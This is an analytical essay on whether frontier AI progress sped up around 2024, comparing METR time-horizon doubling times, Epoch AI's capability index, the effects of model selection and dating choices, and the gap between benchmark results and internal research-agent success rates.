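If the best time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.71, or 3.3. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 2^3.33, or 10.

On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line whose slope is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so the speed-up factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one. METR's doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months give a speed-up factor of 1.9, almost the same as the 1.85 that Epoch AI found for the ECI. However, METR's two figures come from different periods and different sets of tasks.

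### Faster models or different tasks?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend line to the length of task that 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 could finish. This length doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The newest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the line. A fit to only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months, but the researchers thought this was too little data to extrapolate from.

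A later estimate for the same year supports their caution. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. The two estimates for 2024 differ by almost a factor of two because a single year contains so few record-setting models.

In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks by removing 15, adding 73 and changing the definition or human completion time of 53 others, which left 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the length of task that 14 models can finish and published doubling times for both the old and new sets of tasks.

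| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

In the column for the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the starting date moves later, so the speed-up was there before METR changed anything. But the 95% intervals are wide. The interval for the whole period, 162 to 223 days, overlaps heavily with the interval from 2023 onwards, 129 to 211 days.

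The columns differ mostly because of the tasks. The revision lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The line is steeper because the early models' time horizons fell and the late models' rose.

METR did not use exactly the same models in both columns, but comparing two models that it tested on both sets of tasks removes that difference. On the original tasks, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later. That is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the revised tasks, it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. Since the models were the same, the faster doubling came from the change in tasks, with perhaps a small contribution from new testing software.

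The figure for the whole period did not change, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks. Instead, it joined their old estimates to the new ones. The joined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the original did. METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, and it thinks they therefore have a slightly different mix of difficulty and a slightly different trend.

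A statistical mistake also exaggerated recent growth. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty term had made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new tasks include some that should take people far longer than any in the original set, and open-ended ones that require judgement, on which models did worse. METR needed longer tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the January set. Because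 the tasks changed, dividing 27 hours by an earlier model's published time horizon would not measure progress alone.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months in the original paper. But it equals 110 days, almost exactly what the original tasks gave for models from 2024 onwards, and is longer than the 89 days on the revised tasks. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already interpreted the January revision as growth of about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. The November figure therefore supports the claim that time horizons grow faster than they did before 2024, but it doesn't show that the doubling time has kept shrinking since.

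### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 set. The other 26 times are estimates. Rein describes one long task, for example, that involves finding two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for producing digital fingerprints. He thought METR had no timed human success on it. Across the whole set, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the human times as expert values.

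Both the timed and the estimated task lengths are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Its published intervals for the length of task an AI can finish are wide even without this noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's January figure was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to just over 12.

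An error that changes every task's human time by the same proportion doesn't affect the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every time horizon is too, and the line on the logarithmic scale moves up but keeps its slope. Errors like this are probably common. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Using the maintainers' times would give much shorter time horizons but might not change the trend. The researchers are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's time horizon.

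*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

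That correction hardly affects the trend because it is similar for all models. Even if it were 28% for the weakest model and 47% for the strongest, it would add only 0.2 doublings to the difference between them, compared with the more than six doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks.

The doubling time does change if the errors depend on task length. Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs for which people had estimated how long a human would take. The doubling time for models from late 2023 to 2024 was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. People had underestimated the time for the easiest repairs by more than for the hard ones, which made the weaker models' time horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

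ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. Recent time horizons would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

METR describes a bias in the other direction. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some whose times are too long by chance, which raises the time horizons of the best models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the results changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but had no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

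A correction that affects only the newest models reduces estimated recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour. The two models' time horizons imply a doubling every 3.2 months without the correction and every 3.9 months with it. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on METR's few public tasks, and leaving those out as well lowers its time horizon to 5 hours and 20 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stays at one hour, the doubling time is then 4.7 months. This is a much larger change than ErnestScribbler found, because a calculation from two models depends entirely on both of them, while a trend fitted to many models depends only partly on the last one. Estimates of the most recent pace are therefore less secure than those of the pace over several years. All three doubling times are still well below seven months.

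### Is this independent confirmation of the ECI result?

The two measures agree closely. A straight-line relation between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Their rates of progress also match. When the index launched, 5 ECI points equalled roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio holds, Epoch AI's estimate of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 corresponds to a doubling every 7.2 months, and its estimate of 15.5 points a year afterwards corresponds to one every 3.9 months.

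The R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that rise steadily over time correlate strongly, even if they have nothing else in common. It is more informative that both measures changed pace at the same time. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, half a doubling in 14 months. It then rose to an hour by February 2025, three and a half doublings in nine months. The ECI's best score was also nearly flat in the year after GPT-4.

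But both series contain the same models, so an unusually strong GPT-4 would create a flat year followed by a steep rise in both. Their agreement is evidence that both measures describe these models correctly. It adds much less evidence about whether the field's underlying pace changed, because the second series adds no important releases.

The statistical methods are also closely related. METR's formula is the ECI's formula with ln *h* in place of capability and ln *t* in place of difficulty. The main difference is that the ECI's difficulty estimates come from the models' own scores, while METR's come from how long the tasks take people. METR's scale therefore depends less on which models take which tests.

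It still assumes that the time a task takes humans has the same relationship to its difficulty for AI models at every length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the period in which the trend appears to bend.

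The flat range probably doesn't explain the bend in METR's published figures. METR's method assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, so it smooths out the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Fast growth also continued beyond the flat range. The time horizon rose from about 30 minutes in October 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months.

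The argument that a shared artefact produced both bends is harder to dismiss. The suspected cause of the ECI's bend is the shift in 2024 towards multi-step benchmarks, whose scores respond sharply to small improvements. METR's tasks are similarly divided between the SWAA tasks, which have one step each, and the HCAST tasks, which are at least a minute long and have many steps. If success on the HCAST tasks responds more sharply to ability, models that improve at a steady pace will seem to speed up once they have mastered the one-step tasks and start gaining on the longer ones. Both measures would then bend for the same reason, so their agreement would not confirm that progress had sped up.

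METR's data contain some evidence of such a division. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, which a single smooth curve can't fit. METR also found that counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes would lower its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon would fall because the fitted curve would no longer have to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

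However, the artefact can't take the same form in both measures. New benchmarks entered the ECI as new models came out, but METR gave the same revised tasks to nearly every re-estimated model released from 2023 onwards. GPT-4's time horizon was already a few minutes, which is past the boundary between the two collections, so crossing that boundary doesn't explain why growth stayed slow for another year and then sped up.

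The most direct check is to leave out the one-step tasks, as Kwa and colleagues did in an early analysis that used only HCAST and RE-Bench. The time horizon doubled about every six months for models from 2023 to early 2025, and about every three months for models from 2024 alone. The speed-up therefore appears among the longer tasks too. However, the analysis covered only ten models, two of them from 2023, and its error bars were very wide.

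The time horizon is some separate evidence that progress was faster after early 2024 than in the year before. It is much weaker evidence for any exact ratio between the recent pace and the pace before 2023, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute. The early part of the seven-month trend therefore depends almost entirely on one-step tasks, and rerunning those models on longer tasks would only produce more scores of zero.

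## How does the choice of models and dates change the answer?

Anyone who tests for a speed-up has to choose where the series starts, which models count and how to date each one. On both the ECI and METR's tasks, the evidence on early progress comes from a handful of models, so these choices matter most for the years before 2024. Epoch AI publishes its scores, so readers can change one choice at a time and refit the lines.

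### The starting date

In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the best score rose by about 8 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024. Most of that rise had happened by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. From then until GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score gained only 1.45 points, or 1.4 a year.

The table below keeps the breakpoint at 8 April 2024 and refits both segments after dropping the earliest records one by one.

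| First record used | Records | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GLaM (December 2021) | 16 | 7.3 | 15.6 | 2.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022) | 15 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Excluding the pre-2023 models hardly changes the later slope but reduces the earlier one by two-thirds, so the speed-up factor more than triples. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that progress sped up, but its estimate of 1.85 for the speed-up factor does not hold without those models.

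A series that starts at an unusually strong model has a flat early segment, which exaggerates acceleration, while an unusually weak first model makes that segment steep and understates acceleration. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis starts at GPT-4 because Epoch AI considers it the first frontier model in its standard data. That rule is sensible for coverage, but it starts the series at an unusually strong model.

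### Uncertain early scores

GPT-4's 90% interval in the December 2025 data runs from 115 to 133. If its true score was 133, the best score did not rise until o1-mini, 18 months later. If it was 115, the best score rose by about 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. With the narrower interval in the September 2026 data, the same calculation gives between 0 and 6 points a year. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty would shift the scores of GPT-4 and its successors together.

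Starting the fit in 2021 makes it much less sensitive to GPT-4. Leaving GPT-4 out of the 17 records changes the early slope by less than 0.1 points a year, because GPT-4 lies near the middle of the early segment. But the slope then depends on models with even more uncertain scores, such as Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, whose intervals span 27 and 33 points.

### More releases, higher maximum

The best of many models tends to score higher than the best of a few, even if the typical model is no better. If scores follow a normal distribution, a single model has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one model does so is 21% with ten models and 68% with 50.

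| Number of models | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

A large but constant number of releases each year would raise the line of best scores without changing its slope. The line would get steeper only if the number of releases grew, and the effect diminishes quickly. Doubling releases from 50 to 100 adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation to the best score.

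Epoch AI's September 2026 list includes 50 models from 2023, 62 from 2024 and 60 from 2025, so the number per year hardly changed around the time of the bend. But most of the 2023 models were small and had no chance of setting a record. Two models from 2023 (counting from GPT-4) broke the record or came within five points of it, compared with 19 from 2024 and 26 from 2025.

The growth in the number of contenders could have produced part of the apparent speed-up. If contenders' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, going from two contenders to 20 raises the expected best score by about 4 points, nearly as much as the 4.7-point step that Epoch AI finds at the release of o1-mini. This estimate is probably too high, because GPT-4 was so far ahead that few models could come within five points of it, and because several of the later contenders are versions of the same model and so are not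 independent draws. The effect also shrinks as the number of contenders rises. Going from 19 to 26 adds less than half a point, which can't explain why scores kept rising at 14 points a year.

### Four ways to draw the line

In its April 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- **Record-setters:** each point is a frontier model, as in the December 2025 test.
- **Named releases:** the points are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
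- **Daily maximum:** the points are the daily values of the best-score line.
- **Daily interpolated:** each day has a point on a straight line between one record and the next.

The last version is about the pace of releases. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year, the leader has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

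More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by exactly 12 points a year. The developer releases a model at the start of each of the first two years, then every two months from the start of the third.

| Year | Average daily maximum | Gain | Average interpolated score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 6 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
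| 3 | 29 | 17 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 41 | 12 | 42 | 12 |

The daily maximum shows a surge in year 3 because the public no longer waits a year for each improvement. Interpolation removes the surge, but it requires the next record, so it doesn't work for the days since the latest record.

The daily versions also give more weight to long gaps between records. GPT-4 set only one of the 17 records but held it for 352 days, about a quarter of the period from Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro. Those 352 identical values contain no more information than one score, so a test that treated them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. When Epoch AI checked how stable its rankings were, it partly allowed for this by dropping blocks of 10% of the days instead of single days.

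The main conclusions held in all four versions, so frequent releases or minor variants are unlikely to have produced the whole bend. But all four versions use the same scores and release dates, so their agreement is not evidence that those scores and dates are correct.

### One developer at a time

The results are less uniform when each developer is considered separately. The rates below are based on three large models from each developer, with scores from the September 2026 list.

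| Developer | Models compared | Points a year to mid-2024 | Points a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Fable 5 | 11.1 | 16.5 |
| Google | PaLM 2-L, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 15.5 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved at nearly the same pace since mid-2024. Before that, OpenAI's scores barely rose while the other two gained 11 or 12 points a year. OpenAI's pace therefore appears to have increased sevenfold, Anthropic's by half and Google's by about a quarter. Each rate depends on only two scores, and the interval for Google's PaLM 2-L runs from 106 to 127, so the Google figure in particular could be far off.

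The rivals' progress in 2023 appears as a flat stretch in the best-score line, because they were still behind GPT-4. A single developer's trend includes all of its progress, although catching up with a known result is probably easier than going beyond it. Acceleration is therefore more likely to appear in the best-score line than in a single developer's trend, which favours a steady pace. The pace of the field as a whole was presumably somewhere in between.

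### Release dates and unreleased models

Developers finish models before they release them. If the delay is always the same, every date is late by the same amount and the slope doesn't change. If the delay *L* changes over time, the measured slope is:

measured slope = true slope / (1 + *L*′)

Here *L*′ is the change in the delay per year of development. If the delay shrinks from six months to three over one year, 12 months of progress reaches the public in nine months, and the pace looks a third faster than it was. If the delay grows from three months to six, the same progress takes 15 months to reach the public, and the pace looks 20% slower.

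Epoch AI lists two dates for o3, its announcement on 20 December 2024 and its release on 16 April 2025. With the earlier date, o3's score of 147.1 comes three days after o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer sets a record. The slope for reasoning models then falls from 14.2 to 13.1 points a year.

Epoch AI's December 2025 series mixes announcement dates with release dates. Three of its first four record-setting models (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) were never publicly released, so they are dated from when their developers described them. Later models are dated from when people could use them. If the early models were also dated a few months later, the early slope would be steeper and the speed-up smaller.

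Developers may now be waiting longer to release their most capable models, which would hide recent progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partner organisations were already using the model before its public release. Claude Fable 5 followed in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, described it as the first public model of the Mythos class. This single case does not establish a trend, and outsiders rarely learn when a developer finished a model.

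### Effort settings

Many recent models let users choose how much inference compute to spend on an answer. Epoch AI calculates the ECI from a model's highest score on each benchmark across all the settings tested, to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

This rule favours newer models in two ways. They can raise their scores by thinking for longer, which GPT-4 could not do. They also get more attempts. For example, Epoch AI's data lists Claude Opus 4.6 under five settings, from no thinking to maximum effort. If five settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of them would score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, just as having more releases raises the maximum.

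OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are Pro versions, and their lead over the standard model has grown.

| Release | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

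At 14 points a year, a lead of 3 points equals about two and a half months of progress. But the trend doesn't depend much on the Pro versions. Dropping them all and identifying the records again lowers the slope for reasoning models only from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. The trend may depend more on longer thinking in the standard versions, which this comparison doesn't remove.

Whether any of this counts as a bias depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what AI can do at any price should use the highest setting, but a study of how quickly developers are making better models should compare models at the same cost per task.

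### Scores that change after publication

Epoch AI warns that each refit of the ECI can shift existing scores slightly, and the index has grown from nearly 40 benchmarks at launch to 59.

Small shifts in scores can change which models count as record holders. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported. In Epoch AI's early July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led 161.3 to 161.0, which would leave Fable 5 out of the series of record scores. In September, Fable 5 was ahead again, 162.5 to 161.7.

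The slopes change less between versions than the rankings do. Between GPT-4 and o1-mini, scores rose by 7.1 points a year in the December 2025 version and 7.0 in the September 2026 version. Between o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, they rose by 14.8 and 13.9 points a year. The ratio of the two rates fell from 2.1 to 2.0. Revisions can't change the rate between the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they can only change how the rates before and after that stretch compare with it.

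Changes to the method could affect the answer more than new data. Barry (2026) describes the switch to a Bayesian fit in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the new fit can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 23 points. The data don't determine which cut-off is right, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the index. The choice probably matters most for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

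Corrections to benchmarks have a similar effect. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, so it divides scores on that version by 0.57, the highest possible score. A score of 5% becomes 9%, and 50% becomes 88%. The gap in log-odds between the two scores grows from 2.9 to 4.3. Re-estimating the benchmark's slope removes part of that increase, but the correction still tends to move strong models further from weak ones.

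The Bayesian fit offers a better way to decide what counts as a record. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot. The Bayesian fit gives a 72% probability that Astra is more capable. An analyst could use such probabilities to weight uncertain records instead of treating every small lead as real.

### What to check

Most of these choices push a result in a predictable direction, and a reader can ask for a specific check on each.

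| Choice | Likely effect on the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at GPT-4 | Towards acceleration | Speed-up factor for several starting dates |
| Starting at Gopher | Away from acceleration | The same |
| Counting every release while contenders multiply | Towards acceleration | Trend for named flagship models only |
| Using the daily maximum while releases become more frequent | Towards acceleration | Interpolated version |
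| Following a developer that was catching up | Away from acceleration | Several developers side by side |
| Using release dates | Towards acceleration if delays shrink, away if they grow | Announcement dates where known |
| Taking the highest effort setting | Towards acceleration | Best score at a fixed cost per task |
| Using the latest version of the index | Either | Same test on archived versions |

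Several choices can push the result in the same direction, so it also helps to change them together. Dating o3 by its announcement and dropping all the Pro versions lowers the slope for reasoning models to about 12 points a year. That is still about 1.5 times the steepest early slope in the table of starting dates, 8.3 points a year. If the early period starts at GPT-4 instead, its slope is 2.7 points a year and the ratio is about 4.5. The slope rises in both cases, but the size of the increase depends more on how the analyst treats the models of 2021 to 2023 than on anything released since.

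## Is the speed-up general, or confined to tasks that are easy to score?

Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison sped up, and all three consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warned that other kinds of task may not have seen the same acceleration. AI models could be worse at those tasks, or their progress on them could have followed a different course, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, if time horizons on real work were always a tenth as long as on benchmarks, they would still double just as often, and any speed-up would appear in both at the same time.

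### The measure that did not speed up

The fourth measure was the coding test WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI adjusted the scores for guessing and for the highest possible accuracy on each question, then fitted a single capability scale, much as it does for the ECI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a constant pace fitted this test best. One is that developers had not aimed their recent RL training at such restricted conditions, so the models kept improving at their old pace. The other is that a year of data from before reasoning models may be too little to detect a change. For example, if a measure has five records spread evenly over a year, with a typical scatter of 3 points around the trend, the standard error of the slope is about 3.8 points a year. An increase in pace from 7 to 14 points a year would be less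 than two standard errors, even if the later slope were known exactly.

The method also made a jump in late 2024 hard to detect. For WeirdML V2, the first round of predictions used data up to January 2025, so the fitted curves already reflected the first reasoning models' scores.

WeirdML V2 is a programming test with automatic scoring. If its scores really are rising at a steady pace, easy scoring alone is not enough to produce a speed-up, and what developers choose to train for matters more.

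### Why mathematics and programming suit RL

Reinforcement learning needs a score for a very large number of attempts. A computer can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests, in seconds, but the value of a choice of research direction may take months to become clear.

Benchmark builders also want tasks that are cheap to run and score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that this makes benchmark tasks easy to improve on with RL, and probably easier for models than real work in the same field. It adds that benchmark builders may favour fields where they expect progress soon. Published benchmarks would then show faster progress than a random sample of tasks would.

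Training for one kind of task can make a combined index rise faster even if progress on other tasks doesn't speed up. Suppose every skill improves by 8 points a year, and skills with checkable answers make up 60% of an index. If developers then train for those skills and raise their improvement to 20 points a year, while the rest stay at 8, the index will rise by 15.2 points a year, nearly twice its old pace. The kinds of test that supply most of the ECI's data also have the most influence on it, although the ECI is not a simple average.

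A developer could also target one particular measure. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its models' time horizon by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems like METR's, because only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most. On METR's curves, doubling a task's length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If those 14 tasks alone determined the result, solving eight instead of seven would lengthen the time horizon by about 40%, and solving nine would nearly double it. METR fits its curves to all the tasks, so the real effect would be smaller.

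This shows that targeting could work, but not that anyone did it. Ho and colleagues found only a small advantage on benchmarks that developers advertise. Their check would not detect training on a broad class of tasks, such as software repair, because that raises scores on advertised and unadvertised benchmarks alike. Such training also gives models a real skill, so the resulting speed-up would be real but limited to that class of tasks.

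### Driving, clicking and watching videos

In a 2025 comparison, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks for which it could find public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
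| Tesla's self-driving system | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

AI is much further behind on computer use than on software, but it is improving at a similar pace on both. The fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling puts computer use about two years behind, matching METR's own estimate of the lag. Part of the gap may come from poor tools. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

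Self-driving improved about one-fifth as fast as the typical software benchmark. This is good evidence that AI progresses at different rates in different areas, but only weak evidence on whether reasoning training carries over to other tasks, because Tesla's system is not a chatbot that writes out its reasoning.

METR could not calculate a meaningful time horizon for video understanding because questions about longer videos are not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, which reflects the benchmark's questions more than the model's ability.

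The doubling times are rough because, where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that task length and difficulty were related in the same way as on its own tasks. The relation is much stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, so this assumption exaggerated the growth there.

METR saw exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain it could measure, but this doesn't establish a general speed-up in 2024. The LiveCodeBench series, for example, starts with Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, so it has almost no data from before the suspected change. The comparison is stronger evidence that progress was fast beyond METR's own software tasks than that the pace changed in each domain.

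### Tests of judgment

In one of the judgment tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are clearly worse at hard-to-score tasks than at programming, but they have improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Two grades a year apart can show improvement, but detecting acceleration requires at least three measurements on a scale where the distances between grades are known. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

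There is much less evidence from tasks that are hard to score. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project with a written report and a test of conceptual argument.

METR's older tasks provide an indirect check. Kwa and colleagues rated them for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves. This suggests that messiness lowers success rates more than it slows their improvement. However, METR considers even these tasks much less messy than most paid work, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

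### How large is the gap in real research?

The sharpest dispute concerns the work of AI developers' own staff, who now hand much of it to AI agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradicts the benchmark trends. Naam compares time horizons at an 80% success rate, using published extrapolations that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons. For the models in the companies' data, these benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's.

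Naam also gives a figure of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 177 times Google's, so those horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

These numbers seem hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statements. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it specified that the intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how uneven the agents' performance was. The first two rows below give its success rates, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These rates count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in.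 The last two rows come from a logistic curve drawn through each month's pair of rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% success is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, so the internal figure in the comparison looks about right. The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is probably several times too long. METR's longest measured time horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and time horizons at 80% are usually several times shorter (for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes against 59). At 50% success, where both figures depend less on extrapolation, METR's 27 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's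 2 hours 13 minutes. This still compares the best public model from any developer with the agents in use at one company.

The two sides also time different people. METR says its human times are for someone with little context, such as a new hire. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know the code, they would be much shorter for the same task. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so this difference alone could explain a twelvefold gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because real tasks are also messier and often come with incomplete instructions.

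Success without help is a demanding standard because people usually fill in what the instructions left out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Counting assisted successes would therefore have more than doubled the success rate at that length.

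Impossible tasks could distort the 80% figure even more. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a typical METR curve, that cuts the 80% time horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. The flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason for caution with large ratios, because a time horizon of 12 minutes may reflect nearly the same ability as one of 30.

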